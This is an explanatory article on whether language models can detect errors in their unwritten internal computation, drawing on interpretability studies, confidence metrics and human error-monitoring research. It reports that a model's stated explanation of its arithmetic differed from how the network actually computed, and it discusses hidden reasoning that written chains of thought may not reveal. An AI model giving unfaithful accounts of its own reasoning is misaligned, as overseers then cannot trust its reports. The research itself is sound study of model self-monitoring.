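# Can language models sense when their own silent computation has gone wrong?

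## What does it mean for a model's silent computation to go wrong?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. When a question takes several steps, the model can write them out before it answers, or it can answer immediately. If it answers immediately, any steps it took are *silent computation*: they happened in the numbers inside the network and don't appear in the text. Silent computation often produces right answers, but it also fails, and someone who sees only the answer may have no way of knowing.

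It would help if a model could tell when its silent computation had gone wrong. Psychologists call the corresponding ability in people *metacognition*. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the ability to monitor and regulate one's own cognitive processes. The survey finds no agreement about how far language models have it. Some researchers have found behaviour that resembles self-monitoring, while others conclude that models are far from giving useful judgments of confidence. Researchers also use the word in many senses, and everyday phrases are ambiguous too. "The model knows it made a mistake" can mean at least four things, and the mistake may be a wrong answer or a wrong step.

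### How a model gets from a question to an answer

A model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words, single digits, or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer adds to a token's list using that list and those for earlier tokens. The list at a given layer and position is called an *activation*. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that at the bottom of the stack, the list encodes little more than which token is at that position. At the top, a fixed matrix turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. One trip through the stack is called a *forward pass*. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the program then picks a token, adds it to the text, and starts another pass.

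The *token log-probability* is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to a token it produced. If a model writes 49 as two tokens, with probability 0.9 for the 4 and 0.8 for the 9, the log-probabilities are about −0.11 and −0.22. They add up to −0.33, the logarithm of 0.72, which is the probability of the two tokens together. A value near zero means the model gave almost all its probability to the token it produced. This measure of confidence takes little compute, but it is crude, because a model may split its probability between "49", "forty-nine" and "The answer is 49", which all give the same result.

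The expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 equals 49, and the usual intermediate steps are 21 and 42. A model can write these steps down before it answers, which is called a *chain of thought*, but if it must answer straight after the equals sign, it has to do the calculation inside the network. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, does this correctly, and researchers have found traces of 21, 42 and 49 in its layers, in that order.

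*Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes both routes using the same two stages. The model produces a trace of intermediate steps, then an answer that depends on the question and the trace. In a chain of thought, the trace is text that anyone can check, but when the model answers at once, the trace consists of activations, which researchers have to check indirectly. A network also has a fixed number of layers, and work reviewed in *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this number limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass. Writing down 21 gets around this limit because the model can start from it in the next pass.

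A model that writes out a chain of thought still computes silently, because each token it writes comes from a separate forward pass. The model's explanation of how it reached an answer may also differ from how the network computed it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table, using a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits from column to column.

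### Sound steps and right answers

*Fidelity* is how closely the internal steps match those the task requires. A model can have sound steps and a wrong answer, or faulty steps and a right one. With some invented slips, the possibilities for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 look like this:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | 21, 42, 49 form inside; the model writes 49 | 21, 42, 49 form inside; the model writes 47 |
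| Faulty steps | 21, 43, 49 form inside, because two slips cancel; the model writes 49 | 22, 44, 51 form inside; the model writes 51 |

Real models make errors similar to reaching 49 and writing 47. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had picked the wrong candidate out of about fifty. A simple classifier that read the model's last layer still identified the right candidate 74% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. This is good evidence that the right value was available to the model, but weaker evidence that every step leading to that value was sound.

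When a bad step leads to a wrong answer, the model may have failed to recall a fact or failed to combine the facts it recalled. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked two large open models for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. They put a row of meaningless dots between the question and the answer and decoded the activations over the dots. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, the two atomic numbers were the top two decoded numbers in 55% of cases, compared with 34% when it answered correctly. Their sum reached the top two in only 2% of the wrong cases, compared with 22% of the correct ones. The model had recalled the atomic numbers but failed to add them. On questions about the letters in a capital city's name, the capital itself was harder to find in the activations when the answer was wrong, so some of those failures began with the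 fact. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, also found failures to combine known facts. Llama 3 8B answered every component question correctly for 2,508 multi-step questions but got 1,294 of the combined questions wrong.

A model can reach the right answer through faulty steps, so checking only its answers can miss the fault. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model, from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions. When the lines of each problem were shuffled, the model learned to combine the numbers as though their order did not matter. If a is 5, this method gives the right answer for b = 9 + a, and the error shows only when a problem asks for 9 − a. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in the leading large models of the time.

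Written reasoning gives some idea of how often models reach right answers through faulty reasoning, because graders can read the steps. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) has a category for right answers where the model skipped required steps, and *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses "miracle steps" for solutions that go wrong and then suddenly arrive at the correct result. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 right answers in mathematics (6.6%) had a process score of 3 or less, where covering every standard step earns 7. Such rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) analysed 24 written traces that contained a mistake but ended in a right answer. In 22 of them, the model had repaired the mistake or was only exploring, or the mistake did not affect the conclusion, and in the other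 two the model was right by luck.

*When Shallow Wins* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81.6% of a mathematics model's right answers came through "computationally inconsistent pathways". This figure does not show how often the model's silent steps were wrong, because the score behind it does not test whether any intermediate value is correct. The score combines the similarity of activations across two runs, the number of sudden jumps in activation size compared with the expected number of steps, and a measure of how the model uses its depth. Moving the cut-offs by 0.05 shifts the share of responses that count as faithful between 18% and 26%.

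Another difficulty is that a task seldom requires one particular list of steps. A model could work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 as 8 + 34 + 7, never form 21, and make no mistake. The lookup-style addition of 36 and 59 is unusual but not wrong. Even the order of steps is uncertain. *Layer-Order Inversion* found that, on questions that chained several facts, the final answer often became decodable at an earlier layer than the facts it was supposed to depend on. A fair test of fidelity has to check whether the steps are valid for the problem, and a mismatch with the textbook method doesn't show that they are invalid.

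### How to score confidence

*Verbal confidence* is a rating or phrase that a model gives to express how sure it is of an answer, such as "80%" or "4 out of 5". Researchers mainly score it on calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match actual rates of success. For example, about 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model rates at 80% are right. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well confidence separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gives 60% for every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity. If it instead gave 20% for every right answer and 10% for every wrong one, its sensitivity would be perfect, even though its calibration would be very poor.

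The usual measure of sensitivity is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

AUROC = P(right scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose a model gives four right answers the ratings 5, 4, 4 and 2, and three wrong answers the ratings 4, 2 and 1. That makes twelve pairs:

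| Rating of the right answer | Against a wrong answer rated 4 | Against one rated 2 | Against one rated 1 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |
| 4 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |
| 2 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ |

The points come to 9½ out of 12, so the AUROC is about 0.79.

A high AUROC for answers may be no evidence that a model can tell sound steps from faulty ones. For example, suppose a model attempts 100 problems. It has sound steps and a right answer on 60, faulty steps and a right answer on 10, sound steps and a wrong answer on 5, and faulty steps and a wrong answer on 25. If it rates every right answer 5 and every wrong answer 1, its AUROC for answers is 1. To compute the AUROC for steps from the same ratings, we compare each of the 65 sound cases with each of the 35 faulty ones, which makes 2,275 pairs. The sound case has the higher rating in 1,500 pairs and ties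 in 725. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.82.

The AUROC of 0.82 arises entirely because sound steps usually lead to right answers, and the model has no sense of the hidden steps themselves. Among the 70 right answers, all rated 5, the AUROC for sound against faulty steps is exactly 0.5. To show that a model can sense its hidden steps, an experiment has to compare sound and faulty steps among answers with the same outcome, which requires some way to observe the steps.

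### Reading activations and changing them

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. If there are several possible labels, it computes one total for each and picks the largest. Researchers fit the weights on activations for which they know the property, then test the probe on new ones, without changing the language model. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) fitted probes to Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign of three-digit additions. In the last layers, a probe could predict the first digit the model was about to write about 92% of the time. A probe could also predict the first digit of the correct sum over 90% of the time, on a set of problems half of which the model got wrong. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probe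 is probably not doing the addition itself but sharpening partial, noisy information about the result that is already in the activations, since the two numbers to be added were readable as early as layer 5 and the correct sum only in much later layers.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) uses prompts that differ in a single token to show several ways that probes can mislead. In all four models tested, these comparisons revealed a digit from the question at the last token of the prompt, yet an ordinary probe trained on 45,000 questions read it with at most 52% accuracy. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a value is absent. Even an irrelevant colour word left a trace at that position, so a probe that seems to read a computed value may be reading the inputs to the computation. Even when a probe does read a value, the model may not use it there. When questions asked for the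 capital of the country containing a given city, the unnamed country was readable at the last token with at least 92% accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing the whole activation at that token had no effect.

To find out whether an activation matters, researchers change it and see whether the answer changes. This is called an *intervention*. A common form is *activation patching*, which Lin and colleagues describe as three runs. One run takes the original problem, say (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, whose answer is 49. Another takes a variant, say (6 + 17) × 2 + 7, whose answer is 53, and stores its activations. The last run repeats the original problem but copies in a stored activation at a chosen layer and position. If the model's score for 49 drops, the activation replaced there carried something the answer depended on. Other interventions edit a single concept. To complete "The number of legs on the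 animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider without mentioning it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that swapping the component for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

### What "the model senses its error" can mean

Suppose a model writes 51 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and someone says it sensed its error. This could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

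The weakest claim is that the activations contain an error signal, meaning information from which a probe can predict whether the answer is right. Sun and colleagues built such detectors for addition, and most exceeded 90% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. One design used two probes, one for the digit the model was about to write and one for the correct digit, and raised a flag when they disagreed. But the researchers' software compared the two digits. A network can hold both 51 and 49 without any part of it detecting the mismatch. Detecting it would require what psychologists call second-order confidence, a partly separate evaluation of the answer. Finding the right content is also a different test from finding a sign of error. In models that read images as well as text, *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) found that probes were better at identifying which items belonged to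 the correct solution than at predicting whether the model would answer correctly.

A stronger claim is that the model's report reflects the signal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives evidence that stated confidence draws on information that the network stores just after the answer and that goes beyond token log-probabilities. Much of the information in the activations may still not reach the report. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes had a higher AUROC than the same models' stated confidence in all three subjects tested, by 0.09 to 0.15 on factual recall and logical reasoning and by less in mathematics.

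Sensing an error may instead mean that the model uses the signal in its behaviour, by declining to answer, checking again or working for longer. A model can report low confidence without acting on it. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) collected confidence ratings from nine models before and after they reasoned about 100 questions. Accuracy generally rose with confidence, but low confidence did not consistently lead to more reasoning in any of the models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives a more favourable result for a narrower decision, whether to abstain from a multiple-choice question. Internal confidence drove that decision, and the models could not deliberate in writing because they had to reply with a single token.

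The most demanding claim is that the signal is about the model's own processing. A model might give its answer of 51 low confidence because sums with brackets and two-digit numbers tend to go wrong, which anyone could guess from the question. Or it might do so because it computed 4 + 17 as 22 this time. In the second case the model would have *privileged access*, meaning information that an outsider who sees only inputs and outputs lacks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) shows that the two are easy to confuse. On tests in which models classified their own states, a linear probe did as well as the models, although it used only the vectors for individual tokens, before any layer had combined them. Those results therefore do not require privileged access, though they do not rule it out. Researchers can test for the difference by altering an activation so that 42 becomes 43 while keeping the wording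 of the sum the same. Confidence based only on the wording should not change, so a drop would suggest that the model's confidence depends on its processing.

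## How do psychologists test whether people notice their own errors?

Psychologists can't watch the intermediate steps of a person's thinking, so since the 1960s they have given people tasks in which slips are common, withheld the results, and recorded what the people do next. Researchers who study language models have borrowed several measures from this work.

### Correcting an error without being told

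Rabbitt (1966) timed people on three tasks that required choosing the right response to each of a stream of signals. When they corrected a wrong response, the correction came 100 to 150 milliseconds sooner than an equivalent correct response. In another experiment that year, Rabbitt gave people no external sign that they had made an error, but they still corrected most of their errors, and did so faster than they responded to any signal on the display. Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2020), in *Errors and Action Monitoring*, conclude that people have a fast internal signal of their own errors.

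That signal could be only a sense that something went wrong, or it could include the right response. A later study by Rabbitt helps distinguish these possibilities. In one condition, people corrected each error by making the response they should have made, and in another they made the same response to every error. They were faster and more accurate when they made the right response. If they had known only that they had made an error, the common response should have been easier because it requires less knowledge.

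In one experiment that Vidal and colleagues describe, people corrected their errors in 179 ms on average, compared with 382 ms for a correct response to a new signal. A muscle becomes active at least 70 ms before the finger presses a key, so the correcting movement began only about 110 ms after the error. Rabbitt explained such fast corrections by proposing that evidence keeps arriving after a person has responded. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) recounts his comparison with a committee that decides before all the votes are in, then discovers its mistake as the rest arrive. In support of his explanation, people detect fewer errors when the stimulus is very brief or when the next one follows quickly.

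In the early 1990s, researchers found a sign of error monitoring in electrical recordings from the scalp. A common task is to identify the middle letter in a row such as SHS while ignoring its neighbours. Under modest time pressure, people get more than 20% of the misleading rows wrong. A negative wave called the *error-related negativity* accompanies these errors. According to *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, it starts about 6 ms before the wrong response and peaks about 80 ms after it.

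Yeung and Summerfield give good evidence that this wave does not mark the moment when a person notices the error. In some experiments, people had to look away from a target that appeared on a screen. They corrected every wrong eye movement but were aware of only half of them. The early wave was equally large for errors they noticed and errors they missed. A later positive wave, which usually peaks 200 to 400 ms after an error, appeared clearly only when they noticed the error. So the brain can register an error, and even correct it, without the person being able to report it.

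The later wave also varies in size. In a difficult brightness task, the experimenters changed the payments to make people more or less willing to call their own answers wrong. The wave was larger when people were more confident that they had erred, and they reported an error when that confidence passed a threshold. Whether people report an error therefore depends on where they set that threshold as well as on what they sense.

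### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, distinguish noticing a problem from acting on it. They divide thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a model of what the object level is doing. *Monitoring* is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. *Control* is the flow from the meta-level back to the object level, which starts, continues, changes or stops the work. A student who realises that she hasn't learned a word is monitoring, and if she then goes back to study it, she is exercising control.

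In one experiment that shows how badly this loop can work, Nelson and a colleague told students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly in a test. The students later recalled 49% of the items. They may have believed they knew the material, which is a failure of monitoring, or they may have stopped studying despite their doubts, which is a failure of control. Nelson and Narens suggest that monitoring can fail when people judge an item while it is still in short-term memory, because retrieving it easily then tells them little about whether it has reached long-term memory. Their preliminary results suggested that people predict later recall more accurately if they wait briefly before judging.

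Behaviour after an error can also mislead an observer. People usually respond more slowly on the next trial, which looks like caution, but Vidal and colleagues argue that two processes contribute to the slowing. The error first briefly disrupts attention, which makes another error more likely. If the next stimulus comes late enough, people then become more careful and their error rate tends to fall. An experimenter therefore needs to measure accuracy as well as speed to show that someone has used an error signal well.

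### Separating self-knowledge from skill

If two people rate their confidence after each answer, the one whose ratings have a higher AUROC may just be better at the task, not better at judging their own answers. Maniscalco and Lau (2012) argue in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* that earlier measures of metacognitive sensitivity do not separate it from task skill or from a person's bias towards certain responses.

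Their solution uses *signal detection theory*, a standard model of how people tell two kinds of stimulus apart. Each stimulus produces an internal response, which we can think of as a single number. This number varies from trial to trial, so each kind of stimulus produces a bell curve of responses. The person gives one answer if the number is above a cut-off and the other answer if it is below. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). An experimenter can estimate it with this formula:

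d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

For stimuli A and B, the hit rate is how often the person answers "B" when B appears, and the false-alarm rate is how often they answer "B" when A appears. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. With rates of 69% and 31%, d′ is about 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.

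In this model, confidence depends on how far the internal response lies from the cut-off. When d′ is high, right answers tend to come from responses far beyond the cut-off, while most errors come from responses that only just crossed it, so errors are easier to spot. For a person who favours neither answer and uses the evidence perfectly, the AUROC of confidence rises from about 0.66 when d′ is 1 to about 0.80 when d′ is 2, entirely because the person is better at the task.

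*Meta-d′* corrects for this. It is the d′ that would produce the observed confidence ratings if the person had used the evidence perfectly when rating confidence. Because it is in the same units as d′, we can divide one by the other. Here are two invented people who see A and B equally often:

| | Right answers | d′ | AUROC of confidence | Meta-d′ | Meta-d′ / d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84% | 2 | 0.73 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
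| Ben | 69% | 1 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |

Ana has the higher AUROC. Her answers show a d′ of 2, but her confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal judge with a d′ of 1.5. Ben is worse at the task, but he makes full use of the information he has when he rates his confidence.

A ratio above 1 means that confidence contains more information than the answer did. Maniscalco and Lau suggested that such values come from estimation error or from a cut-off that shifts between trials. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, reply that experimenters see these values routinely, and that we should expect them if people obtain further evidence after they choose or have evidence that the choice did not use.

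### Why the same evidence can't reveal an error

In a footnote to *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, Maniscalco and Lau (2014) point out a puzzle about how people can conclude that they have just made a mistake. Someone who always chooses the likelier of two options should always judge that choice more likely right than wrong.

Suppose an agent has to say whether some dots are moving left or right, and both directions are equally common. It receives one piece of evidence, x, which is +1 on average for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, with noise of standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule gives

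P(right | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x/σ²))

If σ is 1 and x is 0.3, the probability of "right" is 65% and the probability of "left" is 35%. The agent answers "right" because it is more probable. Its confidence is the probability that this answer is correct. If it calculates that probability from the same x, it gets 65% again. If the dots are really moving left, the answer is wrong, but the agent's confidence is still 65%.

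No other value of x would let the agent conclude that it erred. The probabilities of the two directions always add up to 1, and the agent always picks the more probable one, so it can be unsure of its choice, but its confidence can't fall below 50%.

The conclusion is slightly weaker with more than two options. If the evidence gives three answers probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the agent picks the first and correctly believes that this answer is probably wrong, but it still can't identify a better one. This matters for language models because most questions people ask them have many possible answers.

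A system that draws its choice and its confidence from the same signal has *first-order* confidence. Two well-known animal studies seemed to show that brains work this way. Yeung and Summerfield describe how Kiani and Shadlen trained monkeys to report the direction of moving dots with an eye movement, and sometimes offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The monkeys took the certain reward more often when the motion was weak. On those trials, neurons that normally track the evidence for a choice fired at a level midway between their usual levels for chosen and rejected targets. Kepecs and colleagues recorded from rats as they told odours apart. After a rat chose but before it learned the outcome, neurons in its orbitofrontal cortex fired differently for right and wrong choices, even when the choices were equally hard. The researchers could explain this with a model in which evidence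 for the two options builds up separately and confidence is the difference between the totals.

These results don't establish that the rats' brains had detected their errors. Fleming and Daw show that first-order confidence also tends to be lower after errors, because errors usually come from weak evidence. In their simulations, stronger stimuli raised confidence in right answers and lowered it in wrong ones, whether or not confidence was first-order. Yeung and Summerfield give more weight to changes of mind. In one experiment, people moved a handle towards one of two targets about 20 cm away and sometimes swerved to the other, more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The dots they were judging vanished when the movement began, so people must have kept processing evidence they had already received.

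The simplest way to allow for this is to let evidence accumulate after the choice. Suppose the agent answers "right" when x is 0.3 and then receives another sample of −1.1. The total is −0.8, and the same formula gives "right" a probability of 17%, so the agent can conclude that it was probably wrong.

Fleming and Daw's *second-order* model is more general. One internal signal drives the choice and another drives confidence. Both depend on the same stimulus, but each has its own noise, and the two may be correlated. The part of the system that rates confidence has no access to the signal behind the choice, so it infers how likely the choice is to be correct from the confidence signal, the choice itself, and the reliability of both signals. Fleming and Daw note that a person would make the same calculation to judge someone else's answer. If a reliable colleague answers "right" rather than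 "left" and you have no idea, you should still think "right" is likely. In one of their simulations, the system was about 70% confident even when the confidence signal favoured neither direction. When that signal strongly disagrees with the choice, confidence drops below 50%. If the two signals are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the model becomes first-order and can no longer detect errors.

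This model predicts, unusually, that people should judge their accuracy better after choosing than before, because the choice is itself evidence. Fleming and Daw found support for this in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied earlier. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better when they decided first and rated their confidence afterwards. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two more experiments in which metacognitive efficiency, which the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ measures, improved when information about the person's own response was available.

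### What people's confidence tracks

Visual working memory is probably the closest human parallel to silent computation, because people hold information in mind without writing anything down. Rademaker, Tredway and Tong (2012) briefly showed people three or six striped patches, then asked them to reproduce the angle of one patch from memory and rate their confidence. When people were more confident, they were less likely to be guessing, and they reproduced the angle more precisely when they did remember the patch. But people only had to remember the patches, while silent computation also transforms items through several steps. People who can tell that a memory is imprecise may not be able to tell that they combined two clear memories in the wrong way.

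Confidence can also depend on cues that tend to accompany accuracy but don't guarantee it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites evidence that people judge how well they have memorised something partly by cues such as its familiarity. *Metacognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, warns similarly about fluency, the ease with which information comes to mind. Fluent answers are often correct, but someone who reasons in a hurry may overlook part of a problem and feel sure because the answer came easily.

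Caziot and Mamassian (2021) argue that confidence in perception follows self-consistency more than accuracy. They biased people's perceptual judgements, for example by having them adapt to a stimulus beforehand, and found that confidence shifted in the same way as choices. People could tell when their perception was unreliable, so that they might answer differently next time, but not when it was biased. Someone who makes the same mistake every time may therefore be very confident. The counterpart in a language model is output consistency, which is how much its answers agree when researchers sample the same question repeatedly.

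People are even worse at explaining their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly all denied that it had any effect. This resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaccurate account of how it added 36 and 59.

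But a person's confidence may still be informative even when their explanation is wrong. Rabbitt's subjects could tell that they had pressed the wrong key without knowing why, and the shoppers had no errors to notice. Nelson and Narens take Nisbett and Wilson's warning seriously but still use people's reports, comparing introspection to a telescope. Early astronomers trusted what they saw through the telescope, whereas a specialist in optics studies where the image is accurate and where it is distorted. Nelson and Narens likewise treat a confidence rating as data to be checked against performance.

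### Which tests carry over to a language model

Researchers can easily apply Rabbitt's basic design to a language model by withholding feedback and seeing whether the model corrects itself. His timing evidence is harder to apply, because a model of the kind described earlier runs through the same number of layers for every token, however hard the question is. People's corrections were informative because they came too quickly to be fresh responses to the display. A model can examine its answer in later passes, which is something like processing after a decision. But the question is still in its input, so a model that corrects itself may just have solved the problem again.

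The argument about first-order confidence applies to a model's token probabilities, with some changes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test Google's Gemma 3 27B for second-order confidence, with the model picking its most probable token at every step. A model that samples tokens at random will sometimes write one to which it gave a low probability. Its probabilities would then favour a different answer, and it could detect the error without a second signal. Picking the most probable token each time still doesn't guarantee the most probable complete answer. Suppose the first token of one answer has a probability of 60% and its second token 50%, which makes 30% for the whole answer. Another answer might begin with a 40% token and continue with certainty, for a total of 40%. The model would write the first answer because its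 first token is more probable, even though the second answer is more probable overall.

Meta-d′ needs more care because it suits tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a statement is true, and assumes that the internal evidence follows bell curves. An open question has no obvious pair of stimuli from which to calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Liu and colleagues describe newer measures of how much information confidence ratings carry about accuracy, which rely less on these assumptions. Whichever measure researchers use, the underlying problem remains that if one model answers more questions correctly than another, a difference in the AUROC of their confidence may reflect the difference in skill.

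Second-order confidence is also possible without privileged access. In Fleming and Daw's model, judging oneself and judging another person are the same calculation. A language model could therefore read its own answer, evaluate it separately, and catch an error just as it would catch someone else's. To show privileged access, researchers have to compare the language model with an outside judge that sees the same question and answer.

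*Can LLMs Introspect?* adds that even an accurate report about an internal state may not come from self-monitoring. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number in the network passed a threshold. It might be right every time without representing its own state in any richer sense. Research on animals faced a similar problem. Critics could explain apparent signs of uncertainty in first-order terms, without self-monitoring, and progress required neural as well as behavioural evidence. Researchers can examine a language model's activations much more easily than an animal's brain, and they can change those activations and run the same question again.

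## What can a model work out without writing it down?

Recent models do a good deal of silent computation, so there is something for them to monitor. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems. The model solved 45% when it had to answer immediately and 91% when it could write out its reasoning first, so it solved about half as many silently as it did in writing. One of the problems asks how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. Opus 4.5 answered it correctly when the prompt repeated the problem five times.

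A model could also do well by remembering the answers, so Greenblatt rejected several better-known sets of problems. Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of those immediately, and its success was unrelated to their difficulty. On the new set, its success fell steadily as difficulty rose, as we'd expect if it was mostly working out the answers.

### Extra tokens with no content

Greenblatt also added filler between the problem and the answer. Counting from 1 to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, and so did 300 words of placeholder Latin or repeating the problem five times. The gain was larger on arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, where counting to 100 raised the score from 47% to 59%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained nothing, and the earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus. Repeating the problem raised Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53% to 68%, but filler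 lowered it to 32%.

Filler tokens can help because they give the network more positions to work in. But they don't allow a longer chain of dependent steps, because a filler token doesn't carry a result back to the first layer as a written 21 does.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models, some of them newer. Their term "invisible reasoning" means much the same as silent computation. The models saw ten worked examples and then had to answer at once, with or without the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. Some of the results were:

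| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Four-digit multiplication, no filler | Four-digit multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
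| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

GPT-5.5 got almost everything right without filler, while GPT-5.2 got less than a quarter of the arithmetic right. The figures for Opus 4.6 and the two GPT models are less reliable than the rest because the researchers could not write the beginning of these models' replies, so the scores may depend on which replies they counted. The margin of error for Opus 4.6's 91.7% is about twice that for Opus 4.5's 57.0%, which suggests that they counted far fewer replies for Opus 4.6. For all the models, the researchers also relied on a setting in the companies' services to turn off written reasoning.

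A gain from filler doesn't prove that the model used the filler to work on the question. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, it still improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication on prompts without worked examples. The filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model spread its attention. Greenblatt's description of the filler results as very basic metacognition seems too strong, because a network can benefit from extra positions without monitoring anything.

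Brauer and colleagues found better evidence, in the two open models they studied, that a model can work on a question while it processes filler. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. To test what information the filler carried, they paired questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 with questions that added the same number to a different fact. They then copied DeepSeek V3's stored activations for 100 dots of filler from its run on one question into its run on the other. The answer to the first question typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. So the dots carried information specific to the question, and this information affected the answer.

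Brauer and colleagues also decoded the steps of the equations. Without filler, the steps appeared in successive layers, all at the position where the model was about to answer. With filler, they appeared in the same order through the layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote its reasoning, each step appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to spread out the ordinary silent computation rather than replace it with a hidden chain of thought.

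### How the J-lens reads unwritten steps

The simplest way to read an activation from an intermediate layer is to apply the fixed matrix that turns the top layer's activations into token scores. Researchers call this the *logit lens*. It works well near the top, but lower layers may encode the same concept in different numbers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced a correction for this, the *Jacobian lens* or *J-lens*.

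To build it, they start with the activation h at layer ℓ and position t, and ask what would happen if one of its numbers changed very slightly. The change would affect the top layer's activations at that position and at later ones. A table of all these effects is a *Jacobian*. It has a column for each number at layer ℓ and a row for each number at the top. The researchers average these tables over 1,000 passages of text, over all positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

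J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average table and then apply the model's usual final steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the list of numbers, W_U is the fixed output matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation inclines the model to output it, now or later.

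Suppose an activation has only two numbers and, on average, the later layers swap them. Then J turns (0, 3) into (3, 0). Suppose the output matrix scores "spider" by the first number and "the" by the second. If we ignore the rescaling, the J-lens gives "spider" a score of 3 and "the" a score of 0. The logit lens skips the swap, so it gives "spider" a 0 and "the" a 3.

The averaging separates a model's general tendency to say a word from the way one passage uses it. Another method, the *tuned lens*, fits a table that predicts the model's final output from its earlier activations. But an activation for "spider" often comes before the answer "8", so the tuned lens tends to show "8" and skip "spider". A tiny change to an activation is less likely to trigger the step from "spider" to "8".

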